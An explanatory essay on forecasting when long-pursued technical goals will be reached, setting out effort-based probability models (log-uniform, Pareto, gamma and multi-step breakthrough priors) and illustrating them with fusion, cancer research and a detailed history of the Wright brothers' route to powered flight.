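# Why some long-standing technical goals are reached suddenly while others keep receding

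## What does it mean for a goal to be reached suddenly or to keep receding?

Technical goals differ greatly in how long people pursue them and in how that pursuit ends. Inventors worked on powered flight for about a century before the Wright brothers managed it in 1903. Physicists have worked on controlling fusion, the process that heats the Sun, since the early 1950s, but no fusion power station exists. Governments, companies and forecasters often have to judge how close such a goal is, and sometimes the only figure they have is the amount of work already done. How useful that figure is depends on what makes the goal hard. Past work is evidence about the chances of success if success comes from accumulated work, but it may be poor evidence if success depends on a new idea or on a tool that another field happens to build.

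A *goal* here is a technical aim stated in advance, with a recognizable point at which it counts as reached. *Effort* is the total money, researcher-years or computation people have spent on it. *Difficulty* is the total effort they have spent when they reach it, which nobody knows beforehand. Five well-known goals illustrate the range.

| Goal | Serious work began | Reached | Disputed point |
|---|---|---|---|
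| Powered flight with a pilot | About 1800 | 1903 | How much control and distance make a hop into a flight |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | 1970s; regular blind tests from 1994 | 2020, with the AI system AlphaFold 2 | Whether accuracy on most single proteins amounts to a solution |
| Proving that four colors suffice for any map | 1852, when the question was new | 1976 | Whether a proof counts if it needs a computer to check its cases |
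| Controlled fusion power | Early 1950s | Open | Whether a net energy gain in a laboratory shot counts |
| The "war on cancer" | 1971, with the US National Cancer Act | Open | Whether cancer is one problem, and what winning would mean |

The date a goal is reached depends on how the goal is defined. On April 7, 2025, the National Ignition Facility, a laser installation in California, obtained 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from a target to which its lasers had delivered 2.08 megajoules, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. By that measure, net fusion energy has been achieved. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, counts one machine in the world that has achieved it. But the gain excludes the electricity the lasers consume, and a power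 plant would require much more than a single shot. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set the goal as central electric power stations for commercial use, which has not been reached.

### Three senses of "sudden"

A goal can be reached suddenly in calendar time, meaning that decades pass with little to show and then most of the visible progress comes within a few years. This is what people usually mean by "suddenly", but it is the weakest of the three senses because effort is rarely spread evenly over the years. Suppose the cumulative effort on a problem doubles every five years. Then the most recent five years always contain half of all the work ever done on it. A success in those years looks abrupt on a timeline, even though they contained as much work as all the years before them.

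Suddenness in effort is a stricter condition, which requires that most of the progress come from a small fraction of the total work. This happens when one person solves in a winter a problem that a whole field had worked on for a century. Only this kind of suddenness bears directly on whether difficulty varies smoothly with effort.

The remaining sense compares the event with what experts expected. Expectations are hard to recover after the fact, so the research group AI Impacts used past trends instead. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a *discontinuity* as a jump in some measure of performance, measured by how many years early it arrived. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so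 the discontinuity is 95 years.

The number the method gives depends heavily on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster. An extrapolated trend may also differ from what people expected, since shipbuilders who had seen the plans for the *Great Eastern* were presumably less surprised than the trend line would imply.

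### Three ways of receding

The most familiar way for a goal to recede is for its forecast date to slip. ITER is an international experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. According to the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, its first plasma (the hot ionized gas in which fusion takes place) was expected in 2016 until the date was changed in 2011, and the date later moved to 2019, 2020 and 2025. In 2024 the management put the start of operation at 2034, so the expected wait had grown from five years in 2011 to ten.

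Some of this slippage comes from a change in what the date refers to. The plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test, which ITER's director-general called "rather symbolic", whereas the machine should have more of its systems in place for the 2034 date. The date for using deuterium–tritium fuel, the mixture that fuses most easily, moved only from 2035 to 2039. In June 2026, ITER was still working to the 2024 schedule (ITER, 2026).

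A goal can also stay distant because the planned effort is never made. The 1976 American plan for magnetic fusion described five funding paths. On the fastest, a demonstration plant would run around 1990, and on the middle path, which the planners called aggressive, it would run in 1998. On the slowest, which funded steady research, a practical system "might never be built". The planners put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. Congress wrote the plan's aim into law in 1980, but the government never implemented the act, as Dean (2004) recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. Spread over the twenty years to 1998, that cost averages about $750 million a year. For fiscal year 1997, Congress provided $225 million, in dollars worth less than those of 1978.

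Dean chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan and later spoke for an association that promotes fusion, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, the gap between the plan and the budget is real. It shows that nobody tested the planners' estimate, but not that $15 billion would have been enough.

Finally, the people in charge may redefine the target. In 1996, advisers to the same American program recast it from an energy program to a science program with no target date for a demonstration plant. The target for cancer has been redefined more times. According to Brawley's *A document in perspective*, the cancer program's director in 1975 described the purpose of the National Cancer Act as developing and applying means to reduce the incidence of cancer and the illness and deaths it causes. This description included no number or deadline.

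By January 1984 the National Cancer Institute had made a new commitment, recorded in The Cancer Letter's headline *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*. ACCC's *The next fifteen years*, a 1986 account from an association of community cancer centers, says the reduction was to be measured from the 1980 death rate, with half to come from prevention and screening and half from treatment. In 2003 the institute's director issued a different challenge, to end suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He said explicitly that this did not mean eliminating the disease and was not a promise.

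Both deadlines passed with the aim unmet. The US cancer death rate did not peak until 1991, and by 2023 it had fallen 34% from that peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), which projects 626,140 deaths for 2026. That decline is a poor result compared with the promised halving by 2000, but considerable if the program is judged by the open-ended wording of the 1970s.

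### Yes-or-no goals and the metrics underneath them

The death rate is a *progress metric*, a number that tracks partial progress. Most yes-or-no goals have at least one. Flight has speed and range, fusion has energy gain, and protein prediction has the accuracy of the predicted shape. Even a theorem can have a metric of sorts. For example, mathematicians may prove a theorem about maps for maps with up to a certain number of regions before they prove it for all maps.

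A goal is usually a threshold on some metric, and crossing it can make steady progress look sudden. AI Impacts examined airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. By contrast, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, advanced the record for crossing the Atlantic by more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

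Aircraft themselves made no comparable jump that year. They had been faster than ships for some time, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean. Once their range exceeded its width, a single flight raised the crossing record from the speed of a ship to 106 knots. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this example shows how a jump can happen but not how common jumps are.

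A sudden success is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a breakthrough. The first flight across the Atlantic would have seemed sudden to someone who checked each year only whether it had been done, but someone following the range of aircraft could have seen it coming.

### Estimating the chances from effort alone

Often there is no metric that anyone trusts, and the forecaster is in the position of the second observer. The forecaster can then start with an *effort-based prior*, a probability distribution over the goal's difficulty, and update it on the effort people have already made without success.

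Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple model in a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In this model, a problem remains completely unsolved until people have spent a fixed but unknown amount of resources, D, at which point it is completely solved. He meant the model for one-off problems whose difficulty people cannot guess even to an order of magnitude, such as building an economically efficient fusion reactor. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the problem's true difficulty.

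If one is that ignorant, it is reasonable to treat each doubling of effort alike. Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. The *log-uniform prior* spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D between those limits. The full width of the range is then ln(y/x), effort z has covered ln(z/x) of it, and the chance of success is the fraction covered:

**Chance of success before effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)**

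Suppose solving a problem could plausibly cost anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion, a 10,000-fold range. If equal proportional increases in spending are equally likely to bring success, each tenfold increase has a 25% chance of success and each doubling has a chance of ln 2/ln 10,000, or about 7.5%.

If people have spent $10 million without succeeding, the forecaster rules out difficulties below $10 million and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The highest plausible difficulty is now 1,000 times the effort already spent, so the chance that the next doubling succeeds is ln 2/ln 1000, about 10%. If that doubling fails too, the chance for the following one is ln 2/ln 500, about 11%.

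The chance of success per doubling of spending therefore rises slightly with failure, because less of the range is left, but the chance per dollar falls. After $10 million, an extra million dollars has roughly a 1.4% chance of success; after $20 million, it has about 0.8%. Under this rule, long failure is no reason to give up on the next doubling, although each doubling costs more than the last.

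The upper limit y is largely a guess, but it affects the estimate only moderately. If $10 million has been spent, the next doubling has a 30% chance of success with an upper limit of $100 million and a 5% chance with one of $10 trillion. A *Pareto distribution*, which is a power law, needs no upper limit. Under it, the chance of success from one more unit of effort is α/z, where α is a constant that sets how quickly the probabilities tail off. The next doubling then has the same chance of success however many have failed, and an α of about 0.15 makes that chance 10%. Both versions assume that the problem has a solution, so a forecaster who gives even odds that it has none must halve the 10%.

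Cotton-Barratt lists several situations in which the rule misleads. A project may include a large routine part of known cost, so it cannot succeed for less. People may have a slow but certain method in reserve, which concentrates some of the probability at that method's cost. They may also be able to see that they are not close. For example, nobody thinks that spending another $100 today would produce a fusion reactor today. Progress on parts of a problem does not necessarily help either, because one remaining part may account for nearly all the difficulty.

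The rule also needs the right value of z, which depends on which of the three ways the goal has receded. When a project spends its budget and the date slips, z has grown without success and the update applies as described. When the money never comes, z hardly changes, so a decade of waiting is almost no evidence that the goal is hard. When the target is redefined, it has its own D, and only part of the earlier effort may count toward it. The model describes a single problem, so it may not fit cancer. Cotton-Barratt treats fields made up of many separate problems as a different case in *Areas of endeavour*.

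A more basic assumption is that D can be measured in effort on the goal. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that resources are not all alike and that luck plays a part, but he expected neither to change the results much. The history of the three goals that were reached gives some reason to doubt this. The Wright brothers relied on the gasoline engine, the proof of the four-color theorem on fast computers, and AlphaFold on a public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. Most of the work that went into these tools would not be counted as effort on flight, map coloring or structure prediction. If a goal was waiting on such a tool, then D was effectively out of reach before the tool arrived and modest afterwards, and a forecaster could learn little from the effort spent in the meantime.

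The historical cases may support the log-uniform rule, or success may depend on outside events that measures of effort don't capture. A large enough set of goals could distinguish the two. If the rule is about right, a similar share of the goals should be reached in each doubling of effort. If outside events decide the matter, successes should cluster after new tools and ideas arrive, mostly regardless of how much work came before.

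## How would success arrive if progress were smooth, and how if it waited for a breakthrough?

The log-uniform rule treats a goal's difficulty as a fixed amount of effort that nobody knows in advance. Many people instead imagine that someone has the right idea one day, and that it could as easily have come ten years earlier or later. Others think that some problems stay out of reach until a particular machine exists. Four simple models make these views precise by specifying what each implies about the *hazard*, which is the chance of success in the next unit of effort, given no success so far.

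| Model | What success requires | Hazard if the forecaster knew every quantity | What an observer sees beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | Effort raises a metric to a threshold | Zero until the threshold, where success is certain | The metric rising |
| Random breakthrough | One idea, equally likely to come from any unit of effort | Constant | Nothing |
| Chain of breakthroughs | Several ideas, each building on the last | Starts at zero and rises toward a ceiling | Completed steps, if anyone recognizes them as steps |
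| Outside tool | A tool from another field, then some work with it | Zero until the tool arrives, positive afterwards | Little progress, then the tool |

In practice the forecaster doesn't know the threshold, the rate or the arrival date, and this uncertainty changes the hazards considerably.

### A metric that climbs to a threshold

Suppose every million dollars raises a metric by about the same amount, and the first $50 million covered half the distance to the goal. A forecaster would then expect success after about $100 million in total. Observers can see it coming for years, and the work that reaches the goal is no different from the work before it.

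Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the cost of reaching the goal follows a bell curve centered on $100 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If people have spent $100 million without success, the chance that the next $10 million will be enough is 38%. After $140 million without success, it is 73%. The chance rises because a bell curve gives very little probability to much higher costs.

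If the date of success follows a bell curve, each year of failure makes success in the next year more likely. That is reasonable for building a bridge, but not for solving a problem nobody understands. Davidson rejects the bell curve for this reason in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on forecasting advanced AI. He argues that after 500 years of sustained failure, people shouldn't be growing more confident each year that they are about to succeed. Someone who has spent $140 million on a problem they expected to solve for $100 million should probably start to doubt the estimate.

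Without a trusted measure of progress, a forecaster has only a prior over how much total effort is needed to reach the threshold for success. If the goal hasn't yet been reached, the chance that the next small unit of effort will reach it falls roughly as 1/z, where z is the effort so far.

The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to contribute. Someone who is sure that a problem costs $100 million to solve, and sees that others have spent $95 million, will conclude that another $10 million would solve it. But if the cost could lie anywhere up to $10 billion, with each doubling of total spending equally likely to be enough, another $10 million has about a 2% chance of solving it.

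### A breakthrough at an unknown rate

Suppose a problem needs a single idea, and each unit of effort has the same small chance of producing it, whatever came before. If such ideas arrive at a rate of k per unit of effort, the chance that the problem is still open after effort z is e^(−kz), and the hazard is always k. At a rate of 0.1 per million dollars, the next million spent on a problem that is still open has just under a 10% chance of solving it, whether people have already spent nothing or a billion. Past failure doesn't change the forecast, because the forecaster already knows the rate.

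A real forecaster doesn't. One convenient way to describe the uncertainty is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers. It has two parameters, a and b. The probability density of k is proportional to k^(a−1)·e^(−bk), and the average rate is a/b. To find the chance of no success by effort z, the forecaster averages e^(−kz) over all possible rates:

**Chance of no success by z = (b^a / Γ(a)) · ∫ k^(a−1) · e^(−(b+z)k) dk**

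The integral runs from zero to infinity, and b^a/Γ(a) is the constant that makes the probabilities of the different rates add up to one. This is the integral that fixes the constant for any gamma distribution, except that b+z has replaced b. It therefore equals Γ(a)/(b+z)^a, and the Γ(a) terms cancel:

**Chance of no success by z = (b / (b+z))^a**

The hazard is the speed at which this chance falls, divided by the chance itself:

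**Hazard = a / (b+z)**

McNulty (2021) works through the same integral in *The Pareto-Gamma Mixture*, a paper on insurance losses. The result is a Lomax distribution, a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. Statisticians have used this connection for decades; Lun and Khattree (2021) cite a 1968 paper by Harris for it. When z is much larger than b, the hazard is close to a/z, as under a Pareto distribution with exponent a.

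If a = 1 and b = $10 million, the average rate at the start is 10% per million dollars. The hazard falls to 5% per million after $10 million of failure, and to 1% after $90 million. It falls because the forecaster has learned that k is probably low, though k has not changed and the problem is no harder than before. In *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time often last longer still, Ord (2023) stresses that the change is in the observer and not in the object. He also describes the process as winnowing. If a thousand problems have different rates, people tend to solve the easy ones first, and those still open after a lot of work are mostly hard.

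Ord uses the gamma distribution only for convenience. When he starts instead from a uniform distribution of rates between zero and some maximum, the hazard again approaches 1/z. If he lets each object's hazard grow as a power of time, uncertainty about the scale of that hazard still produces a power-law tail.

This result holds only if the forecaster thinks the rate might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is sure the rate is at least 1% per million dollars, the hazard levels off as it nears 1%. The long tail comes from the possibility that the problem is nearly hopeless, and the exponent a reflects how much weight the forecaster gives that possibility. With a = 1, the chance of success in the next doubling of effort eventually settles at 50%. The exponent of 0.15 behind the earlier 10% figure corresponds to far more weight on very low rates.

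### Why failure alone cannot separate the two views

An unknown fixed threshold and a random breakthrough at an unknown rate both give a hazard that falls roughly as 1/z. The match can be exact. Suppose one forecaster believes in a fixed threshold and has a Lomax prior for its location, while another believes in a random breakthrough and uses the gamma distribution above for its rate. They give the same probability that the problem is still open at every level of effort, so continued failure, however long, is no evidence for one view over the other.

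A century of failure doesn't prove that a problem needs a new idea, since a problem that needs only a very large amount of steady work would look the same. So a forecaster who knows only how much effort has been spent doesn't have to settle which kind of problem it is. Cotton-Barratt expected that allowing for luck would not change his results much, and he was right in the case of a single random breakthrough.

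A large collection of solved problems would not show which view is right either, because both allow similar shares of problems to be solved in each doubling of effort. As Ord notes, one would have to inspect each problem closely or run repeated trials on the same one. If history could be rerun from the start, a problem with a fixed threshold would take the same effort each time, while a random breakthrough would come early in some runs and late in others. Such trials are impossible because a problem can be solved for the first time only once, which leaves only close inspection.

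Telling the two apart requires evidence from before the success. If progress was smooth, extrapolating the metric five years earlier would have given about the right date, and the final gain would be about as large as the ones before it. If success depended on a new idea, the metric would have been flat, or would have risen without bringing the goal closer, until it jumped. Metrics that people tracked at the time are better evidence than ones historians pick out later, because after a success it's easy to find something that had been rising.

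A metric can also move without a reliable trend. Ord describes a quantity that wanders randomly until it first touches a barrier, a mechanism he credits to the writer Nassim Taleb. If a progress metric behaved this way and the barrier were success, the waiting time would have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1/2, and each further doubling of the time waited would eventually have a 29% chance of ending in success. An observer who knew the exact distance to the goal still could not extrapolate a date.

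The choice between the two views starts to matter once there is a measure of progress. Suppose the metric is at a tenth of the required value and has been rising slowly. If progress is steady, success next year is almost impossible. But if success depends on a random breakthrough, the low value is hardly relevant, and the forecaster should keep the probability estimated from the amount of effort.

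### Fallenstein and Mennen's case for the Pareto form

The Pareto form in Cotton-Barratt's essay came from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any mental task a human can. According to *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, Fallenstein and Mennen predicted when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needed, rather than when it would arrive. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, not when it will take off.

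Their forecast therefore concerns the move from a model in which people wait for a breakthrough of unknown difficulty to one in which they can measure the remaining distance. Davidson recommends the same approach for any event with obvious precursors. A prior based on past effort can't usefully date the colonization of Mars, because colonization clearly isn't about to happen, but it might help date the first clear signs that it is coming.

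Fallenstein and Mennen gave three arguments for a Pareto distribution, one of which is dimensional analysis. Like the log-uniform rule, this argument assumes we don't know a problem's scale, but it requires the chance of success in the next doubling to stay the same after any amount of failure. Only a power law has this property.

They also used stable distributions, a family in which the sum of several independent quantities has the same shape of distribution as each of them. All of these except the bell curve have power-law tails. The total size of a project with many parts, each of wildly uncertain size, can therefore have such a tail too.

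The remaining argument applies Laplace's rule of succession to a constant hazard of unknown size. Under the original rule, a forecaster who starts by treating every probability of success as equally likely, and then sees n failures in a row, puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n+2). Replacing separate trials with time or effort gives the random-breakthrough model. This is the easiest of the three arguments to assess because it describes an actual process and shows where the exponent comes from.

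The argument from scale does not determine the exponent. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule under which something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. He started with a prior density proportional to 1/T for the total duration T, then gave long durations still less weight, reasoning that an observer arriving at a random moment would be unlikely to arrive so early in a long life.

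*Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), a critique of the rule, rejects the second step. Survival to the present only rules out total durations T shorter than t, so Gott's result needs a prior proportional to 1/T² from the start. Merely cutting off the 1/T prior below t gives no forecast, because the remaining probabilities add up to infinity. The log-uniform rule avoids this only because it has an upper limit.

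Not knowing the scale therefore doesn't determine whether the next doubling has a 50% or a 10% chance of success. Cotton-Barratt saw no obvious way to derive the exponent by reasoning alone and hoped to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems.

The scale argument also fails near the beginning of a project. Davidson points out that under a Pareto distribution, a project that has failed for one year is as likely to succeed in its second year as one that has failed for 30 years is to succeed in the next 30. But people know before they start that ambitious research rarely succeeds within two years. The b in the Lomax formula corrects this by limiting the early hazard to about a/b.

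The most serious objection is empirical. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay asked whether any set of solved problems had been shown to follow a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt didn't name one, but referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen's justifications and said he wasn't really defending the distribution himself. Their three arguments concern what an ignorant forecaster should believe, and none shows that the difficulty of real problems follows that distribution. Mathematical conjectures are an obvious place to check, because the dates when they were posed and proved are often on record.

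According to MIRI, the paper concluded that if the Pareto form is right, people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. Suppose a problem has been open for 50 years and the median remaining wait is also 50 years. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the chance of success in the next ten years is 17%. Under a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 15 years, it is less than half a percent.

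### Several breakthroughs in a row

Suppose instead that a goal requires three breakthroughs, each of which depends on the one before and arrives at a rate of 1 per unit of effort. The goal is still open if zero, one or two breakthroughs have arrived, so:

**Chance of success by z = 1 − e^(−z) · (1 + z + z²/2)**

The chance of success within the first unit of effort is 8%, compared with 63% for a single breakthrough at the same rate. If the first unit fails, the chance in the second is 26%, and if that fails too, the chance in the third is 37%. The chance rises because people may have completed some of the steps without reaching the goal, and the longer they have worked, the more likely it is that only one step remains.

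Part of the gap between 8% and 63% arises because three steps take three times as much effort on average as one. A single breakthrough at a third of the rate would take the same average effort as the three steps, and would have a 28% chance of arriving in each unit of effort. The chance for the three-step chain starts well below 28% and later rises above it.

These numbers assume that the forecaster knows the rate. If the three steps instead share one unknown rate, with a = 1 as before, the chance of success by z is (z/(b+z))³. With b equal to one unit, the chances of success in each of the first four units, given failure so far, are about 13%, 20%, 18% and 16%. The hazard rises at first because people may be completing steps, then falls because continued failure suggests that the steps are hard. In the long run it again approaches 1/z. A chain can therefore be distinguished from a single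 breakthrough early on, but much less easily after a long period of failure.

Davidson found the same pattern when he simulated AGI development as a sequence of steps with independent difficulties. He compared a ten-step sequence with a single step, giving both the same chance of success within the first 100 years. The sequence had a lower annual chance of success for about 50 years and a higher one afterwards, when the two were within a factor of about two of each other. They stayed close because the forecaster knows only that the goal hasn't been reached, so there may be just one step left.

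He would learn more from completed steps. When breakthroughs share an unknown rate, McNulty's formula for updating a gamma distribution adds the number of observed arrivals to a and the total effort to b. Take a = 1 and b = $10 million again, and suppose people have spent another $20 million. The rate for the next breakthrough is then about 3% per million dollars if they have made none so far, and 10% if they have made two.

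This update depends on the steps being alike. Davidson instead assumes that an easy second step is no evidence about the third, and Cotton-Barratt similarly warns that one remaining part may contain nearly all the difficulty. The forecaster also has to know how many steps are left. In 1900, nobody could have reliably listed the breakthroughs still needed for a given invention, although historians can usually do so afterwards.

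### A tool that arrives on another field's schedule

In the three models so far, success depends on how much people work on the goal. In the outside-tool model, that work achieves nothing until a tool appears, and its timing depends on people in other fields. Once the tool exists, the goal may behave like a steady climb or a random breakthrough, but only work done after the tool arrives counts.

Suppose people spend $90 million before the tool exists. With a = 1 and b = $10 million, a forecaster who counts all of that money estimates a hazard of 1% per million dollars and gives the next $10 million a 9% chance of success. But the $90 million would have failed however easy the problem was going to become, so it is no evidence about the hazard after the tool arrives. The forecaster should count only the money spent from then on, which makes the hazard 10% per million and gives the next $10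 million a 50% chance.

Davidson's forecasts depended noticeably on the date from which he counted research effort. Counting researcher-years from 1956, when AI research began, he gave a high-end estimate of 15% for the chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate rose to 25% when he counted from 2000, roughly when he reckoned enough computing power to run a human brain became affordable, because the later start excluded most of the evidence from earlier failures.

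The weak point of this method is choosing when the work started. Someone who wants an optimistic forecast can always name a recent tool and say the real work began with it. The claim is more credible if people identified the missing tool before it existed, or if several groups made rapid progress soon after they got it.

Failure can still be evidence about whether the necessary tool exists yet. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that people already have every tool they need to reach a goal. If they do, spending $90 million has a 10% chance of failing to reach it, but if a tool is missing, failure is certain. If the $90 million is spent without success, the probability that they have every tool drops to 9%. The chance of success with the next million is then very low, but it could rise quickly if the missing tool appeared. The forecaster would therefore do better to watch neighboring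 fields than to track total spending on the goal.

When a field builds the tool it needs, the tool is one more step in a chain, and the money spent on it belongs in the total. Many tools are only partly the field's own work, because a field can adapt a machine that others invented or pay them to improve it. How much of the earlier effort should count then depends on who built the tool and why.

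## Was powered flight a sudden success?

Powered flight seems at first to have depended on progress in another field, because an airplane needs a light engine and people developed engines mainly for ships, factories and cars. In September 1901 Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who gathered and published the results of flying experiments, told fellow engineers that the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier and that some now weighed 10. The airplane that Wilbur and Orville Wright began designing a year later was to have 8 horsepower and weigh about 600 pounds with its pilot. The engine would have taken up 480 of those pounds in 1886, but as little as 80 in 1901.

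But engines became light enough roughly a decade before anyone flew, so something else delayed flight. Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) described a four-ton machine, built by the inventor Hiram Maxim in the 1890s, that had already shown it could lift itself. It failed because its operators couldn't balance or steer it. The Wrights themselves asked engine makers for an engine that weighed 25 pounds per horsepower, much more than the best engines available.

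### The problem before the Wrights

In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings for lift, a separate device for thrust and a tail for control. Many earlier designers had copied birds, whose wings provide lift and thrust together. Separating the three functions let inventors work on each alone, and over the next century they made much more progress with wings and engines than with control.

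Wilbur credited the German engineer Otto Lilienthal with being the first to understand that balance had to be solved before the other problems of flight. Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides, steering by shifting his body, and discovered that air pushes a curved wing forward as well as up. He died after a crash in 1896. The Wrights estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years. Chanute's book *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) collected scattered records of earlier attempts, and his two-winged glider used bracing adapted from railway bridges.

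Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, gave priority to engine power. One of his unmanned models flew in May 1896, according to the biographical account *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, and he then built a full-size version, the Aerodrome, with government money. On October 7, 1903, it left its launching track above the Potomac and dropped into the river with its pilot, Charles Manly. A second attempt on December 8 also failed.

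### What the Wrights did

The Wright brothers began working on flight in 1899, starting with control. They reasoned that shifting the pilot's body couldn't work on a large machine, because the pilot's weight stays the same while the forces that upset the machine grow with wing area and wind speed. They decided to twist the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. They explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that the control forces then grow in proportion to the disturbances. A horizontal rudder in front made the machine climb or dive.

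Their 1900 glider responded well to the controls but needed far more wind than they had calculated. In 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and got only about a third of the lift they expected. Their calculation took this form:

**Lift = k × V² × S × C**

V is the wind speed, S is the wing area, and C is a number from Lilienthal's tables for the wing's shape and angle. The constant k converts speed into pressure. Engineers had long used a value of 0.005, which they credited to the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. The Wrights' measurements pointed to about 0.0033, and the modern value is 0.00326, according to NASA.

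That correction alone removes a third of the predicted lift. The brothers also found that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high. Because lift depends on the square of the speed, correcting this error removes about a quarter of what remains, leaving half the original prediction. The rest of the shortfall probably came from an inefficient wing curve and from stacking one wing above the other.

In his September lecture, Wilbur blamed Lilienthal's tables as well as the constant. That autumn the brothers tested nearly 50 small model wing shapes in a wind tunnel, at angles from zero to 45 degrees. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they were surprised to find by mid-December that Lilienthal's tables were largely right and the constant was wrong. They also learned which curves worked better than Lilienthal's.

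The Wright brothers still had to solve the problem of turning. When the pilot twisted the wings of the 1901 glider, the side at the steeper angle sometimes dropped instead of rising. It met more air resistance and slowed down, losing more lift than the steeper angle had added. A fixed vertical tail made this worse. The brothers solved the problem with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the wing twisting. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides with the new system, several longer than 600 feet.

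The engine took comparatively little time. Most manufacturers told the Wrights they were too busy, so the brothers designed their own engine, which gave about 12 horsepower. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, had it running on a test block within six weeks. The propellers took months of argument because marine engineers had no usable theory. The brothers treated each blade as a wing moving in a spiral and applied their tunnel data to it. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's.

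On December 17, 1903, Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds and about 120 feet into a 27-mile-an-hour wind. Wilbur's first flight lasted about as long and covered about 175 feet, according to the estimate in Orville's diary, which Smithsonian Education reproduces. Orville then flew a little over 200 feet in 15 seconds, and Wilbur ended the day with a flight of 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust wrecked the machine soon afterwards.

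| Year | Best result | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | About two minutes of gliding in total | Too little lift |
| 1901 | A glide of 389 feet | A third of the expected lift; unreliable turns |
| 1902 | Glides of over 600 feet | No engine |
| 1903 | A powered flight of 852 feet in 59 seconds | Erratic climbing and diving |
| 1904 | Flights of several minutes | The machine could tip over in a turn |
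| 1905 | Flights of half an hour, with turns and figures of eight | Passengers, and a buyer |

The Wright brothers didn't fully fix the airplane's tendency to tip until the end of September 1905. The time they could stay in the air had grown about thirtyfold in less than two years, so most of the improvement that made the airplane useful came after their first powered flights in December 1903.

### Counting the effort

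The Wrights paid for their own experiments and at first spent only what they could afford as recreation. Appell (2011), in the blog post *Looking dumb when you're not in loop*, puts the cost of their first powered airplane at under $1,000 and Langley's government funding at over $50,000. Maxim spent $100,000 before he gave up.

A forecaster in 1903 could have measured effort in dollars and used the Pareto distribution that gives each doubling of total spending a 10% chance of success. Maxim and Langley alone had spent $150,000, so the forecaster would have given the next $1,000 a 0.1% chance. The Wrights' $1,000 excludes their own labor, but valuing that labor at $10,000 raises the chance only to about 1%.

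The result is different if effort is measured in glides. Lilienthal had made about 2,000, and the Wrights made about 1,000 in two months of 1902. If we ignore the smaller numbers that other people made, the same rule gives the Wrights' 1,000 glides a 6% chance of success. The choice of unit therefore changes the estimate about sixtyfold, much more than most disagreements about the prior would.

Wilbur Wright identified the right measure of progress two years before the first powered flight, so choosing it didn't require hindsight. He told the engineers that flight had remained unsolved mainly because nobody had been able to get enough practice. A forecaster could have counted hours in the air, but would have had to trust Wilbur, a bicycle maker, over the head of the Smithsonian.

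Adding up the money spent also combines largely unrelated attempts. Maxim's and Langley's failures were good evidence that a powerful machine would crash if nobody could control it, but weak evidence about whether a controllable glider would fly with an engine added.

Langley's supporters later argued that he had been closer to powered flight than he seemed. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss flew Langley's Aerodrome, and Smithsonian officials presented the flights as proof that it could have flown in 1903. The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect* calls that conclusion unwarranted because Curtiss's team had altered the machine before flying it.

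### Forecasts made just before 1903

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers, made the most detailed case against flight. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, he argued that carrying even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so he concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

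The arithmetic is right but applies only to machines of identical design. The Wrights spread cloth over a light braced frame rather than enlarging a toy, and they used curved wings, which could carry a given weight at a much lower speed than flat ones. Newcomb later imagined a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second with no safe way to stop. The 1903 airplane flew at about 45 feet per second through the air and about 10 over the ground, because it was flying against the wind.

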